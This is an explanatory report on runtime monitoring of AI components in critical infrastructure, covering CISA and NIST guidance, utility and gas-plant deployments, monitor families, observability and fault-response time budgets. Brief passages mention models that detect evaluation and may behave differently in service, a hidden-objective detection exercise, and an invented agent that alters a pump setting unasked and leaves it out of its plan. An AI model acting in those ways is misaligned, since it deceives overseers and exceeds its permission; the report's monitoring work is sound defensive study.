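# Runtime monitoring of AI systems in critical infrastructure: what it reveals, how fast faults are contained, and the limits set by opaque vendor models

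## AI components in critical infrastructure and what runtime monitoring is

Runtime monitoring means watching an AI system while it is in use, so that the people responsible for it notice when it goes wrong. The organisations that run power grids, waterworks, railways, telephone networks, hospitals and payment systems, called operators here, particularly need it because they now use AI components to advise on a process or control part of it. An AI component is a learned model together with the software around it. Operators often buy the component from a vendor, or send data to a model that the vendor hosts, and many vendors do not disclose how their models work. Even then, an operator can install a runtime monitor, which observes the component in service and signals when it may be faulty. Whether the signal comes early enough to be useful depends on what the component is allowed to do and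 how much of it the operator can see.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) controls pumps, turbines and railway signals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts as OT any programmable equipment that senses or acts on the physical world, whether directly or by managing other equipment. This covers industrial control systems, but also building management, fire control and door access systems, so a hospital has OT too. A bank's fraud filter is not OT, although a bank that buys one from a vendor faces many of the same monitoring problems.

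Engineers commonly sort OT, and the office networks above it, by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from level 0, where devices touch the physical process, to level 5, the corporate network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, gives an official account of where AI fits into that hierarchy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote the guidance in collaboration with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several firms that sell network and security products also contributed. The agencies state that following the guidance is voluntary.

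The agencies give examples of AI at each level, some of them established and some only potential:

| Purdue level | What is there | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators in contact with the process | Source of data for training models or spotting large deviations |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models in the controller, for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
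| 2, local supervisory | Supervisory and distributed control systems, and the screens of control-room staff | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings) and production management systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to control-room staff |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Ordinary business IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, for instance to detect threats |

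Predictive models, which estimate a number or a category from sensor data, work mostly at levels 0 to 3, although the level 0 example only supplies data and no model runs there. Large language models, which generate text, work mostly at levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the OT network. CISA and its partners warn that language models can fabricate plausible falsehoods and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

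### What operators and vendors have installed since

Recent deployments mostly fit this picture, though learned models have moved further into direct control than the table might lead one to expect.

Águas do Rio, a water utility in Rio de Janeiro, has used AI to monitor its pumps since March 2026. According to Exame's *Com IA preditiva, Águas do Rio antecipa falhas e acelera consertos* (2026), software from the start-up 2Neuron reads 1,836 voltage and current signals from the electrical panels of 15 pump groups at four sites and uses them to detect signs of worn bearings, imbalance or bad connections. 2Neuron's models are proprietary and process the data in the cloud. Staff receive alerts graded by severity and decide whether to send a crew. In the case the utility publicises, a crew found a worn connection and replaced it in about two hours, compared with the six to eight hours the utility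 estimates for an emergency repair. The utility counts 50 problems treated before they became failures, but nobody can say how many of those pumps would have failed, because the repair removes the evidence.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI controls part of the process rather than only advising operators. Engineer Live's undated article *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes how Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained AI agents on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward). Yokogawa then introduced the agents step by step into the unit that removes acid gases and connected them to the plant's distributed control system. The engineers kept the safety interlocks, which automatically stop equipment whatever the controller commands. The reported savings of 10–15%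 of amine and steam and roughly 5% of power are preliminary and come from the companies, and an operator can learn little from them about how the agents behave when they malfunction.

This kind of control is becoming available off the shelf. Yokogawa's press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that a version of the company's CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard and support for "AI control" would go on sale on 19 November 2026. An operator that renews its control system may therefore acquire an AI component without intending to.

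Language models have been used more for office work than for controlling equipment. In December, the automation company Emerson (2026) announced agents that help engineers with process simulations and planners with refinery schedules and crude purchases. Users direct these agents, which work on models of the plant and don't operate its valves.

It is hard to say how common any of this is. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises a survey by Takepoint Research in which 5.0% of respondents ran AI agents in production for OT cybersecurity and another 16.2% were piloting them. The sponsors sell security products and the questions concerned cybersecurity, so these figures are only indirect evidence about AI use in gas plants and pumps. More relevant here, only 11.9% of respondents had formally identified and reviewed where an AI system's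 decision could directly affect the physical process, safety equipment or continuity of service. An operator that has not done this does not know what it needs to monitor.

NIST is preparing for a wider range of uses. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST would write a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The note's examples of possible systems include agents that respond autonomously to cyber incidents, robots and vehicles, and software that predicts and maintains system stability. At that time, the profile was still a plan, and NIST was inviting contributions.

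### Advice or control, on site or hosted

A bad output from the Rio system has to get past a person before it takes effect, while one from the Fadhili system goes to the equipment, where only the interlocks and the staff watching the process can stop it. CISA and its partners make the same distinction between "passive" AI, whose recommendations the operator can route through its existing change-approval procedure, and "active" AI, which influences control directly and can cause problems that grow before staff notice them. They advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop.

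The line between advising and controlling is less firm in practice. If staff accept every recommendation without reading it, an advisory system effectively controls the equipment. The agencies themselves warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Whether anyone would stop a bad output, and how soon, is a better test of a system's role than its label.

A model can run on the operator's own hardware or be hosted by the vendor. A model on the operator's hardware keeps working when the outside connection fails. With a hosted model, data leave the site and answers come back over a link that adds delay and can break, and the vendor can change the model without anyone touching the plant. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on the premises or without a constant connection. They also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network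 and give the AI system no standing access into it. NSA (2025) repeated this advice among the key mitigations when it announced the guidance. Such a design works much better for an advisory system that e-mails alerts to staff than for a hosted controller, whose commands have to enter the OT network.

### An invented example: the water tank

An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates these distinctions. A water company uses a vendor's model to schedule the pumps for a storage tank with a floor area of 200 square metres. The water is normally between 2.0 and 3.5 m deep and must not rise above 4.5 m. The net inflow (water in minus water out) is at most 6 cubic metres a minute, which would raise the level by 3 cm a minute. The company sees the model's input data and the schedule it produces.

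### Why testing before deployment is not enough

The water company would test the scheduler before using it on the pumps. CISA and its partners recommend starting on dedicated test equipment, moving on to realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and only then continuing the tests in production. These tests can identify a bad product, but they can't guarantee that a product that passes will keep working well throughout its years in service.

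*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) gives several reasons why testing before deployment is not enough. Tests take place in controlled settings that leave out much of the variety of real use. AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input may produce different behaviour. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in service. The last two reasons matter most for generative AI, the report's main concern, since a conventional predictive model with fixed settings will usually return the same answer to the same input. A greater threat to a pump scheduler is drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as operating conditions move away from the training data. If a housing estate is built or a factory closes, the pattern of demand changes, and a test passed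 the year before no longer reflects current conditions.

The report rests on what practitioners told NIST and on what others had written. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of a NIST consortium. The authors put total attendance at over 250, although their counts for the three meetings add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, having started from 23 and followed citations and suggestions from there. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and excerpts from the papers went into the same six categories of monitoring:

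| Category | Question, after Rao and colleagues | At the invented tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the schedules keep the water within its normal range? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does each schedule arrive, and on time? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | Can control-room staff tell a sensible schedule from a bad one? |
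| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Has someone tampered with the level readings that the model receives? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws, standards and directives? | Do the records satisfy the regulator? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does the district get a better water supply over the years? |

The paper outlines the subject but does not provide a set of tested methods, and it describes best practice as nascent. Operational and compliance monitoring, both of which an infrastructure operator needs, made up a smaller share of the workshop statements and the literature.

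Such an operator can check a model more easily than most users of AI, because the tank's depth gauge provides something close to "ground truth", the correct answers against which to check a model, throughout the day. Rao and colleagues list a shortage of ground truth among the obstacles to functionality monitoring, since in service it is often late, expensive or never available. The pump-maintenance system in Rio has this problem because, as already explained, whoever acts on a warning never finds out what would have happened otherwise.

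### What the operator can see

An operator with output-only (black-box) access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. An operator with internal (white-box) access can also examine the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer) or other internal signals. The water company has output-only access. Moving the model on site would not necessarily change that, since a vendor can deliver a sealed product.

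Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into models among the gaps that affect all six categories. They point to a growing consensus among researchers that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals. The work they cite concerned evaluation before deployment, and they apply it to monitoring on their own judgement. They also cite an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This was a single exercise, and a hidden objective is harder to detect than a schedule that overfills a tank. Still, an operator who could see only the model's outputs would have been in much the same position as the team that failed.

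However, the model is only one part of what the operator watches. Observability is how well someone can infer a system's condition from the available signals, and it can be poor for the scheduler but excellent for the water. The company owns its gauges and can read them without the vendor's permission, so it can see that the water level is rising when it should be falling, even if it never learns why the model produced a bad schedule.

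### From fault to recovery

A fault's onset is the moment when the component's outputs become wrong enough to matter, whether or not anyone has noticed. The detection delay is the time from onset until the runtime monitor raises an alarm. A person or an automatic rule must then decide whether the alarm is genuine and how to respond. The fault is contained when the faulty component can no longer affect the process, even if the cause is still unknown. At the tank, this could mean cutting the scheduler off from the pumps and switching them to a fallback controller, which is a simpler, trusted controller or a manual procedure. CISA and its partners ask for failsafes of this sort. Recovery is everything after containment: finding the cause, repairing or replacing the component, testing it and putting it back into service.

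The detection-to-containment latency is the time from alarm to containment. The total response time is the detection delay plus this latency, and the time budget is the longest total response time that keeps the process within its safe limits. The delay and the latency need to be measured separately because they have different remedies. A more sensitive monitor can shorten the detection delay, but it does not speed up containment if nobody in the control room has the authority to disconnect the model.

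Drift is hard to fit into this scheme because a model that loses accuracy over months has no single moment of onset. The operator has to choose how large an error counts as a fault; otherwise the detection delay is undefined. The decision step can easily take longer than all the other steps combined if there is no plan for responding. Rao and colleagues quote one participant in the NIST workshops who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

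An opaque model hinders the operator least during containment, because the operator can disconnect a scheduler without understanding it. It hinders detection more if the fault doesn't show in the outputs or the process until late, and it also hinders recovery more. CISA and its partners name longer recovery as one effect of AI that people cannot explain. When only the vendor can inspect the model, the operator may have to run on its fallback until the vendor finds the cause.

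## Choosing what to record and what each signal reveals

The water company cannot look inside its pump scheduler, but it can choose what to record around it. A gauge can freeze, the vendor's server can stall, or the model can turn good data into a poor schedule, and a monitor at one of these points may miss a fault at another. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that monitoring concentrates on the step where the model turns an input into an output, and that none of the sources covered a whole system.

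Recording practice is also uneven. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations and lists what each team recorded. Most of the organisations were in finance or e-commerce and only one group came from industrial technology, so the counts reflect practice in data teams better than in control rooms.

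### Six places to attach a monitor

The easiest place to start is the data going into the model. A monitor can check whether each reading has arrived, how old it is, whether it is within the instrument's range, and whether it is changing faster than the process allows. If the tank's gauge has shown exactly 2.71 m for forty minutes with the pumps running, it has probably frozen. Teams in five of the seven focus groups recorded summaries of their models' inputs, such as the share of missing values.

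Over weeks, the monitor can also compare recent inputs with the training data. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) distinguish data drift, in which the inputs shift, from concept drift, in which the relationship the model learned no longer holds. They explain that engineers without ground truth use shifts in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for accuracy. These stand-ins can mislead in both directions. A hot summer shifts the inputs without necessarily making the schedules worse, and Leest and colleagues point out that a team cannot tell from a shift's source or size whether to intervene. If a large factory switches to working at night, the right schedule changes even though the scheduler's inputs (the hour, the weather and the water level) look the same as before.

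Each record should also include the operating conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single overall failure rate can hide weakness in particular situations. Suppose 10 of a scheduler's 1,000 schedules were bad, a rate of 1%. If 8 of those 10 were among the 40 schedules made during storms, the scheduler fails one time in five during storms. Herd and colleagues therefore keep a separate tally for each situation, with an uncertainty that shrinks as evidence comes in. With the usual setting for a two-way tally (safe or unsafe), the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2) after n observations, which is 40% after three storm schedules and about 5% after forty. An operator can start collecting this evidence in shadow mode, where the model calculates outputs that have no effect on the process.

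An output monitor can reject a schedule that is malformed, starts a motor more often than the manufacturer allows, or switches pumps on and off from one minute to the next. The company can also calculate the level to expect by dividing the volume the schedule would add by the floor area and adding the result to the present level. Staff can then question a schedule that leads above 3.5 m before the pumps start. Summaries of predictions were the most common item in the focus groups, recorded by six of seven. However, an output check finds only outputs that look wrong. If the model's forecast of evening demand is wrong and it schedules an extra hour of pumping, the schedule can stay within every limit, and the company's calculation helps only if its own demand forecast is better than the model's.

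The next signal to record is the physical process itself, here the water level in the tank. If a schedule implied 2.9 m at six o'clock and the gauge reads 3.3 m, something is wrong. Any fault that endangers the tank must eventually affect the water level, so this signal covers the widest range of faults. But it comes late and doesn't identify the cause, since a jammed valve can change the level in the same way as a bad schedule. The monitor also needs a gauge that does not feed the model. If both rely on the same gauge and it reads low, the scheduler overfills the tank while the monitor registers a normal level. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and the human senses.

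A monitor with access to a model's internals can compare the model's activations with those recorded when its answers were correct, and flag answers produced with unusual activations. This can reveal doubtful answers that look ordinary. Without that access, the confidence score that some models return with each answer is a partial substitute, though models can be confident and wrong. CISA and its partners call it an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for operational technology.

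Operators can record response times, error counts, memory use and, if the vendor provides one, a version identifier from the computing infrastructure. These signals quickly show when a server has crashed or a link has broken. If a hosted scheduler normally answers in two seconds and now takes nine, its hardware may be overloaded, or the vendor may have changed the model. The version identifier shows only the changes that the vendor labels. A system can also stay available and return technically valid answers while its predictions get worse, which is why Naveed and colleagues call such failures silent.

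Finally, the company can log every occasion on which control-room staff reject or alter a schedule, with the reason and what happened afterwards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, treats a rising rate of interventions or frequent activation of a safety filter as a possible sign of shrinking safety margins, even when no single event amounts to a failure. Leest and colleagues' catalogue has no entry for people overruling the model, so teams may be neglecting a signal that is easy to collect. An override rate of zero is ambiguous, because it could mean either that the schedules are flawless or that staff accept them unread.

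### Which faults show where

The table lists these six signals against six kinds of fault at the tank. "Late" means the fault shows only after it has affected the process or staff have noticed a pattern.

| Fault | Inputs | Outputs | Physical process | Model internals | Computing infrastructure | Staff overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor | Good, with a second sensor | Partial | Good, with a separate gauge | Partial | No | Partial |
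| Drift | Partial | Partial | Late | Partial | No | Late |
| Unfamiliar input | Good if far from the training data | Partial | Late | Partial | No | Partial |
| Software fault | Partial | Partial | Late | No | Good for crashes and delays | Partial |
| Changed model | No | Partial, with a replay test | Late | Good | Good if the vendor labels the change | Late |
| Plausible but wrong output | No | No | Late | Partial | No | Rarely |

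(A replay test sends the same fixed inputs to the model repeatedly and compares the answers.)

The ratings are judgements based on how each check works, because measurements are scarce. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

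A plausible but wrong output is the hardest fault to catch. Without internal access, the company would probably discover it from the water level. For the other faults, some signal could give an earlier warning, if someone has already decided how to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things operators should specify for each condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event. For a frozen gauge, the company might write that it assumes the reading is live and checks it every ten seconds, that an identical reading for twenty minutes with a pump running violates this assumption, that the scheduler must then stop controlling the pumps within a stated time, and that the shift supervisor confirms the event.

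Monitors can also fail by working from stale data, covering too little or losing their connection, so the framework requires local protection that keeps working when central monitoring fails. At the tank, a float switch that cuts the pumps at a set height would be enough.

### Three families of monitor, tested on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three families and tests one from each on the same task, finding the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft.

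A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. An ODD monitor checks rules about those conditions before the model runs, usually with data from additional sensors. At the tank, one rule might allow the scheduler to run only while both supply mains are open.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor flags inputs that are statistically unlike the training data, even if they break no rule. Record demand one night could produce such an input for the scheduler.

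An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor detects signs that the model is failing on the current input, so it can only run once the model has at least partly processed that input. Dario and colleagues separate OMS monitoring from OOD monitoring because models handle some unfamiliar inputs well and get some familiar ones wrong.

The families also differ in what an operator needs to build them. The water company could write ODD rules from the vendor's manual and its own knowledge of the site. An OOD monitor needs the training data, which the vendor may not share, although inputs recorded during commissioning could be used instead. OMS monitors often use internal signals, but some use only outputs, for example by checking a confidence score or whether successive answers are consistent.

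For the experiment, the researchers used a public set of synthetic landing images generated with Google Earth Studio. They kept the 64% of its 12,212 training images that met the position rules in their own ODD. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 runways that the model had never seen. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with it scored below 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

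The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach cone, with limits such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these fell in the extreme tails of the training data. The OMS monitor used values from the model's last layer before the output. The researchers had recorded these values for correct detections in training and enclosed them in numerical boxes. At run time, the monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside the boxes.

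Without a monitor, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The first three result columns below are percentages of all test images. The last column is calculated from them and gives the proportion of rejected images on which the model was wrong.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
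| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the families complement each other, since together they caught about half the errors, far more than any one alone. But a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in the last column, and the ODD and OOD monitors barely beat that. The three together rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of them. An ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions its designers planned for, though, not to predict errors. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors on these ordinary images, and it still missed four in five.

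A second experiment added artificial brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The researchers left out the ODD monitor because the aircraft's recorded position does not change when the picture gets worse. The OOD monitor caught every error at the two higher strengths of noise because it rejected every image, but it missed about 85% of the errors with medium "frosted" blur. The OMS monitor did worse on most of the degraded images and caught only about 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. The researchers' explanation is that a monitor that depends on the model's internal values is affected by the same disturbance as the model. The monitor may also have missed errors for a simpler reason, which is that it examined the values behind each detection and so had nothing to examine when the model found no runway.

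Internal access therefore helped with ordinary images but gave little protection on badly degraded ones. The researchers consider the remaining availability too low for safety-critical use. These simple monitors judged single images, and a system that follows a whole landing approach could also compare successive frames. A water company might accept a monitor that an aircraft maker could not, because a wrong rejection would put the tank on its fallback controller for a while and use more electricity, whereas a landing aircraft would lose a measurement it needs.

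### A log for predictive maintenance

CISA and its partners give a worked example of monitoring for a predictive maintenance system. A machine-learning model has read-only access to equipment data and recommends when to take machines out of service. Each time it runs, the operator logs the time, inputs and outputs. A separate program tracks the downtime the model predicts and flags values outside the normal variation, using a long-established factory method called statistical process control. To use invented figures, if the model usually predicts between 10 and 14 hours of downtime a month for a pump, the program would flag a prediction of 60. Dashboards show the result, preferably on the screens that control-room staff already watch. The example also includes controls on network connections and regular attempts to break the system.

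They also want the logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. If the model and an engineer share an account, nobody can later tell which of them changed a setting.

The statistical check in this example detects sudden changes in the outputs, so it would miss a model that has always underestimated wear on one type of bearing. Finding that kind of error requires comparing the model's output with the condition of the bearing when the crew opens the pump, so the log should also record what staff did about each recommendation and what they found. It should include the model's version identifier and the operating conditions too, which take almost no effort to record at the time and are hard to reconstruct later. The agencies' advice to list every component that relies on the AI's output also applies here, because a wrong forecast may affect a spare-parts system that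 nobody thought to monitor.

### What tool calls add for agents

An agent built on a language model works in several steps and uses tools, such as a database query, a simulation or a function that writes a work order. According to Naveed and colleagues, its final answer can hide loops, unnecessary calls, calls with invalid arguments, partly finished tasks, and unsafe actions that led to a correct answer. They therefore treat the agent's whole path as something to monitor, including its plan, its memory and each tool it calls.

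Suppose the water company asks an agent for a maintenance plan for pump 4. The plan looks sensible, but the log of tool calls shows that the agent requested vibration data for pump 7, got an error when it asked for pump 4, and then changed a pump setting to see what would happen. None of this appears in the plan. A useful log entry contains the tool's name, the arguments, the result, the time and the permission under which the call ran. The duration and number of calls also reveal when an agent is repeating steps without making progress.

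Such a log does not require internal access. When the tools run on the operator's own systems, those systems can record each call as they execute it, regardless of what the vendor discloses about the model or what the agent later reports about its work. However, the log omits calls that the vendor's servers carry out, and it shows which data the agent fetched but not how the model used them. Little independent evidence exists on how well this kind of monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues found that practitioner literature and vendor claims dominate the evidence for generative AI.

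### Checking whether the signals suffice

Control engineers have a calculation that shows whether a set of sensors can determine the state of a process. In their sense, a system is observable if its state follows from the sensor readings over time. For the tank, take two quantities as the state: the level h in metres and the net inflow f in cubic metres a minute. Over the tank's 200 square metres, each cubic metre raises the level by 1/200 = 0.005 m. If the inflow stays steady for a short while, then one minute later

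h(next) = h + 0.005 f

f(next) = f

Each sensor's readings at the start and one minute later can be written as combinations of h and f. The level gauge first reads h, which is 1 × h + 0 × f, so its row of coefficients is (1, 0). A minute later it reads h + 0.005 f, which gives the row (1, 0.005). The rank is the largest number of these rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the rank equals the number of unknowns, here two, the sensor's readings determine the whole state.

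| Sensor | Reading at the start | Reading one minute later | Rank | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | (1, 0) | (1, 0.005) | 2 | Level and net inflow |
| Inflow meter | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Net inflow only |

A gauge that reads 3.00 m and then 3.03 m a minute later shows a rise of 3 cm, which corresponds to the maximum inflow of 6 cubic metres a minute. If an inflow meter reads 6 both times, the tank could be at 2 m or about to overflow. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each new reading repeats the same information about the inflow and adds none about the level.

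Rank shows only whether the inflow can be determined from the level, and real gauges have errors. If the gauge is accurate to 1 cm, two readings a minute apart can misstate the rise by 2 cm and the inflow by 4 cubic metres a minute, which makes the estimate useless when the maximum inflow is 6. With readings ten minutes apart, the worst error falls to 0.4, so the company can determine the inflow from the level but has to wait for a good estimate.

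A monitor rarely needs the whole state. If the water's temperature is a third unknown, the system is no longer fully observable, because the level gauge provides no information about temperature and the rank is only two out of three. A monitor that guards against overflow is unaffected, since it needs only the level. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) states the requirement formally: any change in the state that the sensors cannot detect must leave the safety-relevant quantity unchanged. The level gauge meets this condition for overflow, but the inflow meter does not, because it cannot detect a change in the level. The inflow meter would be enough on its own if the company were concerned only about excessive flow in the supply pipe.

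### False readings and trusted sensors

The rank test assumes that the readings are true. Two level gauges are enough to expose a single false reading, because if one shows 3.0 m and the other 3.6 m, at least one is wrong. They are not enough to identify which. If a third gauge shows 3.0 m, and only one of the three is wrong, the faulty gauge is the one showing 3.6 m. But three identical gauges in the same unheated shaft can freeze together, and then the majority reading is wrong.

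In general, an operator can determine the state despite up to q false sensors only if they could still determine it after removing any 2q sensors. The number doubles because two conflicting explanations of the readings can each require a different set of q sensors to be false, and only a reading from outside both sets can rule one out. If one gauge may be false, the company needs three, so that removing any two still leaves one.

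The company can guard against overflow without knowing which gauge is wrong by acting on the higher of the two readings, though this will sometimes stop the pumps unnecessarily. Al-Eryani proves more generally that a monitor cannot miss a dangerous state if it switches to the fallback controller whenever any state consistent with the readings is too close to the limit, as long as the true state is among those it checks.

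An inflow meter can only partly replace a second level gauge. It can reveal that the gauge is stuck, because the level reading should rise when water flows in. But it cannot reveal that a gauge was installed half a metre too high and has always read 0.5 m too low, because that gauge still shows every rise and fall correctly. This is the same blind spot that the rank test showed for the inflow meter.

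Sometimes an operator can say in advance which sensors it trusts. Al-Eryani studies a mobile telephone network in which a learned controller distributes traffic among cells. Some measurements come from customers' handsets, and others come from counters inside the base stations, which the operator controls. If all the handset measurements could be false, the trusted counters alone must be enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity.

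In the paper's calculation for six cells in a ring, with six handset measurements, this condition acts as a threshold. Two trusted counters were not enough to determine the state, and the monitor could tolerate one false handset measurement. Three counters were enough, and the monitor could then tolerate false values in all six measurements. The tolerable number also depended on which safety-relevant quantity the monitor had to protect. With two counters, it rose from one to two when that quantity was only a single cell's load, and to three when it was only the total load. For some other choices, such as three alternate cells, it stayed at one.

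The best placement was harder to guess. Two counters tolerated two false measurements when placed in adjacent cells but only one when placed as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns that another network could reverse this, so operators have to calculate the placement for their own layout. The results come from simulations of a simplified linear model, and the condition guarantees full protection only when measurements are noise-free. The yes-or-no test is also sensitive to modelling errors. An error of a fraction of a per cent in the network model changed the number of tolerable false measurements threefold, but it changed the underlying margin, which measures how clearly the sensors distinguish one state from another, by only 1%. Operators should therefore ask for the margin as well as the number.

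Under this condition, if the scheduler's tank level readings pass through the vendor's equipment and the company cannot vouch for them, the company needs at least one level gauge wired to its own controller. A trusted inflow meter is not a substitute for this gauge.

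## Working out how much time there is to detect and contain a fault

A trusted gauge measures the water's depth, but the water company still has to choose the depth at which to raise an alarm. It calculates that depth by working backwards from the overflow limit, using how fast the water can rise and how long the company takes to stop it.

### Working back from the overflow limit

The water must not rise above 4.5 m, and at the maximum net inflow it rises 3 cm a minute. If the company needs t minutes to stop the inflow after the water reaches the alarm level, the highest safe alarm level in metres is

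4.5 − 0.03 t

| Time needed after the water reaches the alarm level | Highest safe alarm level |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.20 m |
| 30 minutes | 3.60 m |
| 45 minutes | 3.15 m |
| 4 hours | 2.70 m below the tank's floor |

An alarm at 3.15 m would sound constantly, because that depth is within the normal range. The lowest practical alarm level is the top of the range, 3.5 m, which leaves 1 m of rise, or about 33 minutes. If the vendor's help desk takes four hours to answer, it can help with recovery but not containment, so the company's own staff or equipment must be able to disconnect the scheduler without it.

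The company should use the maximum inflow in this calculation, even if the usual inflow is much lower, because a faulty scheduler may well run every pump at once. At 2 cubic metres a minute, the level rises by only 1 cm a minute, which would give 100 minutes instead of 33.

A signal that arrives before the level becomes abnormal gives the company more time. Suppose the water is at 2.6 m when a bad schedule starts the pumps at full flow. The water takes 30 minutes to reach 3.5 m, where the level becomes abnormal, and another 33 to reach the limit, so the time budget is 63 minutes from the fault's onset. Checking the schedule when it arrives can make all 63 minutes available, instead of the 33 left once the level is abnormal. This is a good reason to check outputs, even though such checks miss many faults.

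### Process safety time and the fault-tolerant time interval

Safety engineers were calculating this kind of time limit long before machine-learning models were connected to industrial equipment. The process industry calls it process safety time. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The definition follows the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508-2. EEMUA adds that the protection should be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

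Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts process safety time from the trip point, the reading at which the protection is supposed to act, because it may be impossible to determine when the original failure happened. (A SIF, or safety instrumented function, is an automatic protection made up of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve.) The refining trade magazine PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), counts from the failure but splits the total into the time before the trip point and the time after it. With a trip point of 3.5 m, the bad schedule at 2.6 m has a process safety time of 63 minutes counted from the failure and 33 minutes counted from the trip point, so an operator who gets such a figure from a supplier needs to ask which starting point it uses.

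Kenexis, a consultancy, finds the standard definition only partly helpful for deciding how fast equipment must respond. A presenter on its *Functional Safety Podcast* describes a standards group's plan to define a "maximum equipment response time" instead. Dearden's starting point has a clear advantage for AI components, because the moment when the water passes 3.5 m is easy to record, while drift has no definite onset.

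Carmakers use the fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262-1:2018 defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out the arithmetic that goes with it:

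fault detection time + fault reaction time = fault handling time < fault-tolerant time interval

The detection time corresponds to the detection delay. The reaction time, which ends when the vehicle reaches a safe state, corresponds roughly to the detection-to-containment latency. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the fault-tolerant time interval as similar to process safety time and calls it unfortunate that the standards do not share one set of terms.

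The intervals in cars are much shorter than at the tank. An explanatory blog post, *FTTI* (2024), gives 500 milliseconds as an example for unintended acceleration. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes a car whose camera system processes ten frames a second and stops recognising an object ahead. By the time the monitor notices, full braking may no longer prevent a collision. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 6 metres if the monitor waits for three more frames before raising an alarm.

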